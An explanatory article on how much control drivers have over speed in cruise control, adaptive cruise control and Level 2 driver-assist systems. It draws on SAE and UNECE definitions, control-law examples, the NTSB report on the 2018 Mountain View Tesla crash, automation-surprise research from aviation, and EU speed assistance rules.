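# User control and predictability in driver-assist speed design

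## What it means for a driver to control and predict an assisted car

A driver-assist system does part of the work of driving a road vehicle while a person stays in charge. Many such systems do a single job, such as holding a speed. A Level 2 system, or partial automation, steers and controls speed together, while the driver must supervise at all times and remains responsible for the car. For decades, drivers chose the speed and the car held it. From the mid-2010s, cars began to read the speed limit. Since October 2025, the US version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, has had no maximum speed setting, and a neural network chooses the speed within a named driving style. The driver's duty to supervise has stayed the same, but the driver's control over the speed and ability to predict it have changed.

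### The supervising driver

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), a standard that engineers and regulators know as J3016. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (a system that can drive wherever a person could). The committee revised the document in 2021 and left the six levels intact, according to Open Road Law Blog's *SAE Updates J3016 Standard for Automated Driving Systems with More Clarity* (2021). The sorting turns on who does which part of the work:

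| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Backup when something fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | A person who must be ready to take over |
| 4 | System, in limited conditions | System | System |

A Level 2 system responds to some events on the road, for example by braking for the car ahead, but the driver has to handle the events it cannot recognise or respond to. This is the core of what SAE International means by "supervise". A supervising driver monitors the system's performance, responds when it does something inappropriate, and completes the rest of the driving. In the standard's example, a driver notices that adaptive cruise control is not keeping its gap to the vehicle in front in a curve, and brakes.

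At Level 4, the person in the car is a passenger, even in the driver's seat, and does not have to supervise the system or respond to anything. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, summarizes the contrast for the public as "You Drive, You Monitor" at Level 2 and "System Drives, You Ride" at Level 4. According to an SAE chart in SAE Update (2022), people are driving whenever a Level 2 feature is on, even if their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. A Level 2 system must disengage at once when the driver asks, while a Level 4 system may delay disengaging, for instance until it has finished a tight curve.

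*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approval rule for Level 2 systems, gives the clearest official reasoning for holding the driver responsible while the car steers itself. Manufacturers do not design Level 2 systems for every situation, and only the driver can handle the rest. UNECE therefore concludes that "there is no transfer in the driver's responsibility for control of the vehicle." This applies even when the system starts a manoeuvre by itself.

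A Level 2 car that goes a month without needing correction is still a Level 2 car, because a level expresses what the manufacturer intends rather than how well the car performs. SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could establish a level. Likewise, a driver who stops watching "still has the role of driver", according to the 2021 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions*. The levels are technical categories, though, and do not create legal duties, which come from traffic law.

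The weak point is human attention. UNECE warns that the better a system works, the more drivers trust it and the less they supervise it. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting tension, in which drivers remain legally responsible while doing less and less of the controlling.

### Three layers of driving

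Standards bodies divide driving into three layers, following a 1985 paper by J. A. Michon. Strategic decisions cover whether, when and where to travel, and by what route. Tactical decisions deal with traffic, such as whether to overtake or which lane to take. Operational actions are small, fast corrections of the steering wheel, brake and accelerator. BSI's *Dynamic driving task (DDT) (updated)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, gives a time scale of milliseconds for operational actions and seconds for tactical ones.

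On a drive to an airport, deciding to leave at seven and take the motorway is strategic. Deciding whether to stay behind a lorry at 90 km/h or pass it at 115 is tactical. Pressing the accelerator harder to hold 115 up a hill is operational.

SAE International classes "selecting an appropriate speed" as a tactical decision, like overtaking and changing lanes. Its standard counts "maintaining set speed" as part of longitudinal motion control, which is operational. So a driver who enters 115 and lets the car hold it has delegated the pedal work but still decides the speed. If the car selects 115 automatically, the driver has delegated that decision too.

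Both cars can be Level 2. SAE's criteria describe the minimum that a system does at each level, and a system may do more without moving up a level, as long as the driver must still complete the work of watching the road and responding. UNECE accepts help with both tactical and operational functions. Two cars can therefore have the same label and place the same duty on the driver, but differ completely in who picks the speed.

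The distinction between picking a speed and holding it is less clear below the maximum the driver sets. Suppose the driver enters 100 km/h and the car slows to 70 for a bend. The driver did not choose 70, but UNECE requires approved systems to be able to adapt their speed to the curvature of the road. Even a car with an ordinary speed setting therefore does some tactical work, though the setting still guarantees that the speed it selects will not exceed the driver's maximum.

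### Control, predictability and transparency

SAE International strongly discourages phrases like "the driver has control" because "control" has one meaning in law, another in engineering and several more in ordinary speech. It asks writers to qualify the word, so this section uses "operator control" to mean the driver's power to set or change what the car does without switching the system off.

The last clause of that definition matters most. UNECE requires manufacturers to give the driver a safe way to override or deactivate the system at any time. An override is a pedal or steering input that temporarily changes the car's behaviour, while a disengagement ends the assistance. If either were enough for control, nearly every Level 2 car would score the same, and adding a speed dial would not make a car more controllable. A driver who can only brake or switch the system off has very little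 control over the tactical decision.

Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019), in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, argue that human control should ideally cover the strategic and tactical layers of driving as well as the operational one. They draw on the idea of meaningful human control, which came out of the political debate on autonomous weapons and has two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to human reasons for acting or not acting. For example, if a driver wants to slow down because children are waiting at a bus stop, the car should be able to respond to that reason. The tracing condition requires at least one person to understand what the system can do and be willing to bear the moral consequences of what it does.

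This supports a speed dial less strongly than it may seem to. The reasons a system tracks can be its designer's, and responsibility can trace to a designer too. A manufacturer could say that its software meets the tracking condition because it follows the engineers' judgement about sensible speeds. But the driver is usually the one legally responsible for the speed, and in that case it is awkward for the speed to follow somebody else's reasons.

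George and colleagues tried to measure how much control drivers feel they have by putting 24 people in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The automation failed to detect a motorcyclist, gave no warning, and steered towards a collision unless the driver stepped in. The more drivers' steering force opposed the automation's, the less they felt that the car understood what they wanted. Resistance to their input also lowered their sense of control. The researchers call the evidence preliminary, and it covers only steering because they fixed the speed at 50 km/h and gave participants no pedals.

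Predictability is how well a driver can say beforehand what the car will do in a given situation. Software that always produces the same output in the same circumstances can still surprise drivers who cannot tell which circumstances matter. Supervision depends on predictability because a driver who must respond to inappropriate actions needs some idea of what the car is going to do, early enough to act. Predictability also depends on mode awareness, which means knowing which state the automation is in and what it will therefore do. UNECE's rule distinguishes an active system from one on stand-by, which is on but sends no commands to the car. A driver who mistakes stand-by for active will predict the car's behaviour wrongly, however consistent the system is.

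Transparency is the extent to which the system shows the driver what it perceives, what it intends and why. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), which presents a method for building robots that work alongside people, similarly treats observability, predictability and directability as distinct requirements. Observability is close to transparency, and directability is close to operator control.

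A car can be predictable, adjustable or understandable without being all three. A car that always holds the posted limit exactly and has no speed setting is predictable but not adjustable. On a road marked 80, the driver can confidently forecast 80 but cannot make it 70 without overriding or disengaging the system. A second car accepts any speed the driver enters but, when set to 110 on an empty road, drops to 95 without showing why. This car is adjustable but opaque, because the driver could turn it down to 90 but cannot tell whether it has detected a hazard or made a mistake. A third car displays a clear and truthful message, "slowing for curve", as it brakes. The driver understands what happened but is still surprised, because the explanation appeared only when the braking began.

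### Three questions for any design

Speed controls have taken many forms since the first cruise control, and three plain questions make them comparable.

A driver may choose a set speed, which is a specific number; a speed offset, which is a margin above the limit the car has detected; or a speed profile, which is a named style such as Chill or Hurry that determines both the system's speed and how readily it changes lanes. The driver may also choose nothing except to turn the system on. A driver who picks Hurry expresses a preference without choosing a specific speed.

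One test of predictability is whether the driver can state the car's top speed beforehand. With a set speed of 110 km/h, the top speed is 110, although the car may well go slower in traffic. With an offset of 10 per cent, it is 88 where the car has detected a limit of 80 and 110 where it has detected 100, so the driver must know which limit the car has detected. With a driving style that has no number attached, the driver may not be able to state a top speed at all. Knowing the top speed is much less than full predictability, since a car that never exceeds 110 can still brake for no visible reason. But of everything the driver might predict, top speed bears most directly on speeding fines and on how hard a crash would be.

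A driver who wants to go slower can turn a dial, which gives the car a lasting instruction, or press the brake, which changes the speed immediately and, depending on the car, may also end the assistance. The driver can also request a calmer driving style, but then has to wait to see the result. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an essay on the limits of human supervision, argues that any need to intervene must allow for the driver's perception-response time, the interval between when a person could perceive a problem and when they start to react. That interval ranges from a fraction of a second at best to tens of seconds in complicated situations that call for thought. A car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres every second. If it has misread a sign and is accelerating at a gentle 1 m/s², it gains 3.6 km/h each second, so a driver who needs three seconds to notice and respond will be going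 about 11 km/h faster by then. A speed ceiling set beforehand works without the driver having to react.

### Preference, legal limit and safe speed

Someone who complains that an assisted car drives too fast may mean that it goes faster than the driver likes, the law allows or the conditions permit. These standards often conflict.

A driver's preferred speed varies. *Using SHRP 2 naturalistic driving data to assess drivers' speed choice* (Schneidereit, Petzoldt and colleagues, 2017) cites Fuller's 2005 hypothesis that drivers try to keep the task at a level of difficulty they find comfortable. That level depends on how skilled they think they are and how much time they have for the trip, among other things, so a strategic decision to leave late can lead to a tactical preference for 120 half an hour later. Melman's doctoral thesis (2022) found that drivers' chosen speed also changed strongly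 with road width. A setting that suits a driver on one stretch of road may therefore annoy the same driver on the next, which is the best argument for letting a system adapt but also a reason to doubt that it will choose the right speed.

The system-determined speed limit is the car's inference of the legal limit from signs and maps, and it may be wrong. The UNECE regulation allows for this by requiring only that a system "shall aim to" determine the limit. It uses that phrase where success may not always be possible and reserves "shall" for requirements that a system must always meet. A car can therefore stay within the limit it has inferred while exceeding the legal one.

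A safe speed depends on current conditions. In myLearners' *Managing speed*, the government of Victoria, Australia, tells learner drivers to consider the posted limit along with how far ahead they can see, other road users, potential hazards, the road and the weather. European policy similarly distinguishes "excessive" speed, which is above the limit, from "inappropriate" speed, which is too fast for the conditions. One or the other is a factor in about a third of fatal crashes, according to the Florence School of Regulation's *Speed and Speed Management in Road Safety Policy* (2020).

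Suppose the limit on a foggy road is 80 km/h. The driver is late and wants to do 90, the fog makes anything above 50 dangerous, and the car has misread a sign and inferred a limit of 100. At 80 the car is legal but unsafe, and slower than the driver wants. At 90 it does what the driver wants and stays within the limit it has inferred, but it is illegal and unsafe. At 50 it is safe and legal, but the driver may well override it with the accelerator. A manufacturer may defend a system because it matches what drivers want, a regulator may object that it exceeds the limit, an owner may find it frightening in the rain, and all three may be right about the same car.

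## Cruise control and adaptive cruise control: the driver picks the number, 1958 to the mid-2010s

Cruise control is the simplest design in which the driver sets the speed. Chrysler first offered it on its 1958 models. The driver reaches a speed, presses a button and lifts a foot off the accelerator, and the car holds that speed. Adaptive cruise control, which reached luxury cars in the 1990s, also uses a sensor to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead and slows the car to keep clear of it. Both systems do the pedal work but leave steering and the tactical decision about speed to the driver. Conventional cruise control is Level 0 because it doesn't respond to anything outside the car, while adaptive cruise control on its own is Level 1.

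Conventional cruise control is mostly easy to predict because the driver sets the car's top speed. Adaptive cruise control also uses a speed set by the driver and follows a rule almost as simple, but it can surprise the driver badly. After following slow traffic for a while, the car accelerates as soon as the road ahead is clear, towards a set speed the driver may have forgotten.

### A loop around a set speed

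Cruise control is a feedback loop. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, lists the parts of such a loop: a desired state, a means of moving the system towards it, and a comparison of the actual state with the desired one, so that a mismatch leads to a further correction. Here the desired state is the set speed, the means is the engine, and the comparison uses the car's measured speed. The simplest version is one line:

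a = c × (S − v)

The controller commands an acceleration a = c(S − v), where S is the set speed, v is the actual speed, and c is a constant that determines how strongly the car reacts to the difference. A car doing 95 km/h with a set speed of 100 km/h is 1.4 m/s too slow. If c is 0.3 per second, the controller commands about 0.4 m/s², which adds 1.5 km/h each second. The acceleration shrinks as the car approaches 100 km/h, and the speed settles there.

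On a 3 per cent climb, gravity slows the car by about 0.3 m/s², and this version of the controller can offset that only when the car is already below the set speed. With these numbers, the car would settle 3.5 km/h below that speed. Engineers therefore add a second term, which accumulates the error over time and keeps adding power until the shortfall disappears. On a descent, a system that works only through the engine may let the car run a little past the set speed.

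The driver can still predict the speed almost perfectly, because the control loop uses only the set speed and the speedometer reading. For the same reason, a car set to 100 will run into the back of a lorry doing 80 if the driver does nothing.

### Adding the car ahead

Adaptive cruise control measures the distance and speed of any vehicle ahead in the same lane, usually with radar. It calculates the speed that would keep a chosen gap behind that vehicle, then aims for that speed or the set speed, whichever is lower.

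Drivers choose the gap in seconds rather than metres. At a gap of 1.5 seconds, the car takes 1.5 seconds to reach the spot where the vehicle ahead is now. That is 41.7 metres at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second) and half as much at 50 km/h. A fixed distance would leave the driver less time to react at higher speeds.

A simple control law that does all this has two lines:

V = the lower of S and u + k × (d − T × v)

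a = c × (V − v)

V is the speed the controller aims for, u is the speed of the vehicle ahead, d is the distance to it, and T is the chosen time gap. The constant k determines how strongly an error in the distance changes the target speed. Carmakers' versions also limit acceleration and smooth noisy measurements, but they choose between two speeds in the same way.

Suppose the driver has set 120 km/h and a gap of 1.5 seconds, and both the car and the one ahead are travelling at 100 km/h. The gap should be 41.7 metres at that speed, but it is only 35, perhaps because the other car has just pulled in. With k at 0.2 per second, the 6.7-metre shortfall lowers the second expression by about 5 km/h, from 100 to 95. Since 95 is lower than 120, the controller sets a target of 95 km/h and commands a gentle deceleration of 0.4 m/s². The distance grows to 41.7 metres, and the car returns to 100 km/h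 and stays there.

From then on, the set speed of 120 has no effect the driver can feel. The driver could change it to 110 or 150 and the car would keep doing 100.

When the car ahead changes lanes, the controller no longer has a distance to keep, so its target jumps from 100 km/h to the set speed of 120. With c at 0.3, it first commands an acceleration of 1.7 m/s², and after three seconds the car is doing 112 km/h. The rule has not changed, and anyone who knew the rule, the set speed and the moment the radar lost the other car could have predicted the result exactly. But the driver may have entered the set speed an hour ago and may not remember it.

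### The exit ramp and the Mountain View crash

Norman told the best-known story of this kind in a 2006 lecture at Berkeley, *Cautious Cars, Cranky Kitchens, Demanding Devices*. A friend he calls Jim was using adaptive cruise control on a crowded highway near San Diego. He drove slowly in the traffic for so long that he forgot the system was on. He then moved to the right-hand lane and took his exit. The ramp was empty, so the car accelerated to highway speed. Jim told Norman that the car had almost got him into an accident.

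Norman repeated the story to engineers at several car companies. They first blamed the driver for not switching the system off before the exit. When Norman replied that people forget, they proposed having the navigation system detect the ramp and slow the car. He objected that navigation systems do not always register that a car has left the highway, and that no designer can anticipate every situation. He also complained that in many cars a dashboard light came on when the driver armed cruise control and stayed on after a touch of the brake had cancelled it, so drivers could not tell from the light whether the system was controlling the speed.

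This is a second-hand anecdote about one driver, but owner's manuals from the same decade warned about the same behaviour. They told drivers to switch the system off before an exit ramp, because it might lose track of the vehicle ahead and accelerate to the set speed.

A fatal crash in California provides a much better record of the same acceleration. On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was travelling south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system at the time, which combined adaptive cruise control with automatic steering. *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) is the crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers. The speed limit was 65 mph, but the driver had set 75 mph and the shortest of seven following gaps, about 0.9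 seconds. On a divided road, the software accepted any set speed up to 90 mph, regardless of the limit.

The car's own log covers the last 15 seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Distance to vehicle ahead (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 14.9 | 69.5 | 98 |
| 9.9 | 65.7 | 84 |
| 5.9 | 64.1 | 82 |
| 4.9 | 63.1 | 80 |
| 3.9 | 61.9 | none detected |
| 2.9 | 62.4 | none detected |
| 1.9 | 65.3 | none detected |
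| 0.9 | 68.4 | none detected |
| 0 | 70.8 | not recorded |

For ten seconds, the Tesla followed a sedan and gradually slowed with it. Then, 5.9 seconds before the crash, the automatic steering turned left, out of the lane and into the gore, the paved triangle that separates a highway from an exit lane. Two seconds later, the car was fully inside the gore, and the cruise control no longer detected a vehicle ahead and began to accelerate towards 75 mph. The car hit a crash attenuator, a cushion at the end of a concrete barrier, at 70.8 mph, and the driver died in hospital.

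In the exit-ramp story, the driver steered away from the traffic, whereas here the automation did. A dashcam in an oncoming vehicle showed the sedan continuing in its lane while the Tesla drove through the gore. The control law treats both cases the same way as a leading car turning off. When the distance measurement is missing, it uses only the set speed.

The Tesla gained 8.9 mph in 3.9 seconds, an average acceleration of about 1 m/s². Because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, the car hit the barrier with about 31 per cent more energy than it would have had at 61.9 mph. The acceleration was a secondary factor in the crash, however. The NTSB found that the probable cause was Autopilot steering the car into the gore and the driver failing to respond because he was distracted, likely by a game on his phone, and relied too much on Autopilot. It also found that he would most likely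 have survived if the state had repaired the attenuator, which another crash had wrecked 11 days earlier.

The log also contains no evidence that the acceleration surprised the driver. The car detected no hands on the wheel, and he never braked. An attentive driver would have seen two orange cones and the barrier before the speed changed. The car gained less than half a mile per hour in the first second, which few people would feel. The crash does show that the safety of a set speed depends on how accurately the system detects the road ahead. Tesla had not designed its collision avoidance systems to detect an attenuator, so the cruise control treated the gore as an empty lane and accelerated toward the speed the driver had set for the highway.

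### What researchers had learned from cockpits and control rooms

Psychologists had described this kind of problem long before family cars had radar. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She begins with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator must then do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, and also check that the automation is working.

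Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a source of information for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. Operators who seldom run a plant by hand also lose the skill and lack a current sense of what the plant is doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over in seconds has to act on very little information.

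She also noticed that automatic control can hide a failure by correcting for a growing fault, so the trend becomes visible only when it is beyond control. "Automatic systems should fail obviously," she concluded. And if a person has to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should make them by a method and at a pace the person can follow, even if another method would be more efficient.

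Adaptive cruise control does well on part of that standard. Any driver can follow its method of choosing the lower of two speeds. But following it in real time also requires knowing which speed applies, and slow traffic hides the set speed much as Bainbridge's controllers hid a fault. If the driver entered 130 by mistake, the car's motion won't reveal it until the road clears.

In a 1989 paper, which the Royal Society published the following year, Norman blames poor feedback rather than automation itself. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power from its outer right engine. The autopilot compensated for the pull to the right until it reached its limit, and by then the crew could no longer work out the cause. The plane rolled and fell 31,500 feet before they recovered it. On another flight, an autopilot compensated for a fuel leak by turning the control wheel to one side. The pilots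 could have seen the wheel move, but they noticed only after the flight engineer mentioned an odd fuel reading.

Norman asks what would have happened if the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", but the autopilot made the same corrections without alerting the crew. Norman sees the same lack of communication in a 1979 crash on Cape Cod that involved no automation. The captain had become incapacitated during the landing, and the first officer didn't notice because this captain hardly ever answered him anyway.

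The comparison partly applies to cars. If Jim had asked a friend to drive at 65 mph where possible, the friend would have understood that this did not include the ramp. Adaptive cruise control lacked that judgement, and it did not remind Jim beforehand that a higher speed was still set. Better feedback could have reminded him, but the ramp would still have been too tight for the set speed.

Sarter and Woods's 1993 report for NASA on pilots and flight computers included a paper titled with a pilot's question, "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" The paper is about mode awareness, which means knowing what the automation is doing and what it will do next. When pilots lose this awareness, the result is what Sarter, Woods and others came to call an automation surprise, in which the system does something the crew did not expect or fails to do something they expected.

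A mode error is narrower. In *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Sarter and colleagues define it as carrying out an intention in a way that would suit one configuration of a device when the device is in another. They treat it as a joint breakdown in which the user has lost track of the configuration and the machine responds to the same input differently in each one. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) compares this to pressing the power button on a universal remote to start the DVD player and switching off the television instead, because the remote was in television mode.

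The usual example from aviation is the Airbus A320 that crashed into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg in January 1992, killing 87 people. Endsley, a specialist in situation awareness, lists the crash as a possible mode awareness error in which the crew entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The same knob on the A320 set the descent angle in one mode and the vertical speed in the other, so "33" could mean 3.3 degrees or 3,300 feet per minute.

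At an approach speed of 150 knots, a descent angle of 3.3 degrees means descending at a little under 900 feet per minute. The same digits in the other mode make the aircraft descend nearly four times as fast, at an angle of about 12 degrees. Nobody could establish for certain what the crew had meant to enter, so mode confusion is a likely but unproven explanation. Whatever they intended, the design was hazardous because a pilot could set the correct digits with the correct knob and still command the wrong descent if the mode was wrong.

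### How far the lessons carry over to cars

Like the Strasbourg knob, a single cruise control button in many cars does different things in different modes. The button is labelled with both "resume" and a plus sign. While cruise control is active, pressing it raises the set speed by one step. On stand-by, pressing it brings back the stored speed. A driver doing 60 km/h on stand-by who wants to go slightly faster may press the button and find the car accelerating to a stored speed of 100 km/h.

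The set speed is less misleading than the Airbus display, because 100 always means 100 km/h, but the car holds that speed only when it isn't following slower traffic. Jim's case therefore fits an automation surprise better than the strict definition of a mode error. He entered nothing wrong. He steered on to a ramp, which would have been harmless with the system off, and the car changed from following traffic to holding a set speed without any command from him. Even a driver who knows the car is following the one in front may not know what it will do when there is no car in front, which is also part of mode awareness.

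In an *Interactions* magazine column, *There's an Automobile in HCI's Future* (2005), Norman wrote that a highly skilled crew has minutes to respond when an airliner starts to fall, while a driver might have a second. The 747 had more than 31,500 feet of air beneath it. In a 2007 Ergoweb interview, *New Book Probes the Machine*, he added that drivers have no training in the automation and are often distracted. Airlines can require pilots to practise with every mode, but a person who borrows or rents a car may never have seen its cruise control before.

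In other respects a car is the easier case. Bainbridge distinguished processes that an operator can simply shut down from those that somebody has to stabilize, such as an aircraft in flight. A driver surprised by the cruise control can press the brake, which stops the acceleration at once. Drivers also practise braking on every trip, so that skill should fade less than the skills of her plant operators. And drivers have only a few modes to learn, compared with the many in an airliner's flight computer.

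Adaptive cruise control on its own also leaves the driver steering, which gives them a reason to keep looking at the road. Bainbridge observed that people notice odd behaviour in whatever they watch as part of their own control task, but may be poor at noticing changes elsewhere. By that reasoning, a driver who is steering should see a tight bend coming but might miss a rising speedometer. This protection weakens when the car also steers, as it did at Mountain View. Later experiments with drivers supervising Level 2 systems tested how much it weakens.

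Norman concluded from this that cars should have either full automation or none, and he counted adaptive cruise control among the dangerous systems in between. The accident record does not support such a broad conclusion. According to IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021), an analysis of insurance claims and other research indicate that the technology may lower crash risk. At their default settings, the systems keep a longer distance than most human drivers do, and they react earlier and less abruptly when the vehicle ahead slows down. They may therefore prevent more crashes than they cause, even if they can confuse drivers at exit ramps.

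### The numbers drivers choose

In a 2021 study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, examined whether drivers use their control over the set speed to stay within the speed limit. Forty drivers from the Boston area each received a car for about four weeks, either a 2016 Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control or a 2017 Volvo S90 with adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that also keeps the car centred in its lane. Both cars let the driver set a speed above the limit. The researchers analysed driving on limited-access highways, using data collected by a consortium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

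Drivers were 24 per cent more likely to exceed the limit with the systems on than when driving manually, a relative increase on an already high rate. *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering*, by Sam Monfort and colleagues (2022), puts the likelihood of speeding in free-flowing traffic at 77 per cent without adaptive cruise control, 95 per cent with it, and 96 per cent with lane centring added. The likelihood of staying within the limit therefore fell from 23 per cent to 4 or 5 per cent.

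Drivers using the systems also went slightly further over the limit. In 55 mph zones, where the effect was largest, speeding drivers averaged about 8 mph over the limit, and the systems added a little more than 1 mph to the excess. Using a common formula that relates speed to crash outcomes, IIHS estimates that this increase raises the risk of a fatal crash by about 10 per cent if nothing else changes. The study did not analyse any crashes, and it left out possible benefits, for example if drivers who set a higher speed also chose a longer following gap.

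The study was small, covering two car models in one metropolitan area, and the drivers chose when to use the systems. People in a hurry on an open road may be more likely both to speed and to turn on cruise control, so part of the difference may come from the circumstances rather than the technology. Still, there is reason to expect some effect, because a driver using the pedal in a 65 mph zone might drift between 62 and 70 and spend some of the time within the limit, while the same driver with a set speed of 70 would exceed it whenever traffic allows. IIHS suggests that the buttons also contributed, because both cars let drivers raise the set speed by 5 mph with one touch.

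An earlier simulator experiment suggests the opposite about speeding. *Cruise Control May Prevent Speeding, But Slow Reaction Times*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of work by Mark Vollrath, Susanne Schleicher and Christhard Gelau, reports that conventional and adaptive cruise control could curb speeding but also delay drivers' reactions. The findings on speeding conflict less than they seem to, because cruise control holds whatever speed the driver enters. It stops a driver who enters the limit from gradually creeping above it, but keeps one who enters the limit plus eight consistently over it.

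Drivers had real control over the set speed, but the car did not check whether it was legal. IIHS considered whether manufacturers should cap the set speed or link it to the posted limit, but noted that if the restriction annoyed the riskiest drivers, they might stop using adaptive cruise control. They would then lose its safety benefits and keep speeding with the accelerator pedal. Linking the set speed to the posted limit also requires a car that can detect the limit, a feature manufacturers were beginning to offer by the mid-2010s.

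## Cars that read the speed limit, mid-2010s to 2023

In the mid-2010s, carmakers began linking cruise control to the posted speed limit. The car could now supply the cruising speed that the driver used to enter, so misinterpreting a sign could lead it to travel at the wrong speed.

### How a car infers the limit

A camera behind the windscreen films the road, and image-recognition software finds the speed signs and reads their numbers. A satellite receiver also places the car on a digital map that stores a limit for each stretch of road. Some cars use only one of these sources. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets the technical rules for speed assistance in new cars, describes a combination of camera, satellite positioning and current maps as the state of the art. Its term for the resulting limit, "perceived speed limit", means the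 same as "system-determined speed limit".

The camera can read temporary roadworks limits that no map contains, but many limits are not posted as numbers. In much of Europe, a sign with a town's name lowers the limit without stating it. A map can supply the usual limit for a town or motorway in these cases, but it goes out of date when the road authority changes a limit.

If the two sources disagree, the Commission wants a numerical sign on the road to take precedence over any other information in the car. This makes sense because drivers must obey the sign, and a new sign should override an old map. But one wrong reading of a sign can then override a correct map entry.

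Some errors start with the sign itself, which may be missing, vandalised, in the wrong place or hidden by leaves. The EU's recognition test leaves out most of these cases. It covers undamaged signs that the camera can see for at least a second, without fog, heavy rain or snow.

Conditional limits are harder because the car must also check whether the condition applies. On French motorways, the general limit drops from 130 to 110 km/h in rain, so the car would have to detect rain. The Commission does not require this. A car that cannot account for the weather, the time of day or a trailer may display the limit for the most common case, which in this example is 130 km/h, even in rain.

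A camera can also correctly read a sign that applies to other traffic. Which?, the British consumer group, lists signs on parallel roads, unofficial signs and digital signs as sources of error. A map can cause a similar mistake if a small error in the satellite position places the car on an adjacent road.

Manufacturers must offer map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years. After that they may charge, although the Commission expects them to keep the system accurate for at least 14 years. The owner of a ten-year-old car who declines to pay may be relying on a three-year-old map.

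Even a correct reading can come late, because the car has up to two seconds after passing a sign to determine the new limit. At 80 km/h, it travels 44 metres in that time.

### From a misread sign to a change of speed

Suppose a 60 km/h service road runs beside a 100 km/h motorway. A driver on the service road is using adaptive cruise control that adopts each new limit automatically. The car's camera reads the motorway's 100 sign through a gap in the barrier. The map has the correct limit, but the system gives the sign precedence and raises the set speed to 100.

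If the car is following a van at 60 km/h, the driver feels nothing, and the only clue is the number on the dashboard. When the van turns off, the car speeds up, and if the carmaker limits acceleration to 1.5 m/s², it is doing 76 km/h after three seconds. This resembles the exit ramp near San Diego, except that Norman's friend had set the high speed himself and might have remembered it.

A car that reads too low a limit can brake unexpectedly. For example, a car doing 100 km/h on the motorway reads the service road's 60 km/h sign and begins to slow. Slowing at 2 m/s², it is down to 86 km/h after two seconds, on an open road where the driver behind has no reason to expect it. According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, a wrong limit can cause harsh braking or acceleration in a car with adaptive cruise control.

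### What the car does with the limit

A misread sign changes the car's speed in some designs but not in others. The table compares four designs on a road where the detected limit drops from 80 to 60 km/h and the driver has been driving at 80.

| Design | What the car does | What the driver decides |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | Flashes or sounds a warning and leaves the speed alone | The speed |
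| Proposed set speed | Offers 60 and holds 80 until the driver confirms | Whether to accept each new limit |
| Automatic set speed | Slows to 60 | Whether to override the car or switch the function off |
| Limit plus an offset of 10 per cent | Slows to 66 | The margin, in advance |

Confirmation lets the driver catch an error before it affects the car. A driver on the service road who sees an offer of 100 can ignore it. However, the driver has to press a button at every change of limit, and one who misses the offer of a lower limit continues at the old speed. An automatic set speed removes the button presses but leaves the driver to correct errors after the car has begun to respond to them. An offset also applies to a wrong limit, so with a margin of 10 per cent, the car on the service road would aim for 110.

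Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2024) is a draft of the tests that the European crash-testing body planned to use from January 2026. It defines "intelligent adaptive cruise control" as a system that takes its set speed from the detected limit "with or without driver confirmation", and awards eight points out of 40 either way. The car should adopt or offer the new speed within five seconds of a change in the limit. The driver may choose an offset of up to 10 km/h and must be able to go faster by pressing the accelerator harder. The system takes over again when the car slows to the set speed. UNECE's later rule for Level 2 systems also covers how the car responds when the detected limit changes.

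### The EU's speed assistance rules

The EU's rules on intelligent speed assistance took effect on 6 July 2022 and have covered every newly registered car since 7 July 2024. They apply in Northern Ireland but not in Great Britain. Nearly all new cars in Great Britain were still expected to have the equipment, according to The Irish Times' *Could drivers become too reliant on new speed warnings and limiters?* (2024).

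Manufacturers may fit either a warning or a speed control function, which tries to keep the car at or below the detected limit. Public descriptions have not always distinguished between the two. The RAC, a British motoring organisation, told drivers in *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July* that the car sounds a warning and then slows down automatically. Some cars do this, but a car that only warns also complies.

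The warning can be a flashing light with a sound, a flashing light with a vibrating or stiffer accelerator pedal, or a stiffer pedal alone. Under the regulation, the sound starts sooner the further the car is over the limit. In a 50 km/h zone at constant speed, it starts after three seconds at 65 km/h or more, and after six seconds at just over 50. It lasts five seconds at most, to avoid annoying the driver. A driver who stays at 60 therefore hears one short warning and then nothing until the speed drops below the limit and rises above it again, or another event, such as a lower limit, resets the system.

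Cruise control needs a separate provision because a driver whose foot is off the pedal can't feel its warning. The car must either try to slow to the detected limit or give the visual and audible warning. A driver can therefore still set cruise control above the limit in an approved car, but will hear a warning for a few seconds.

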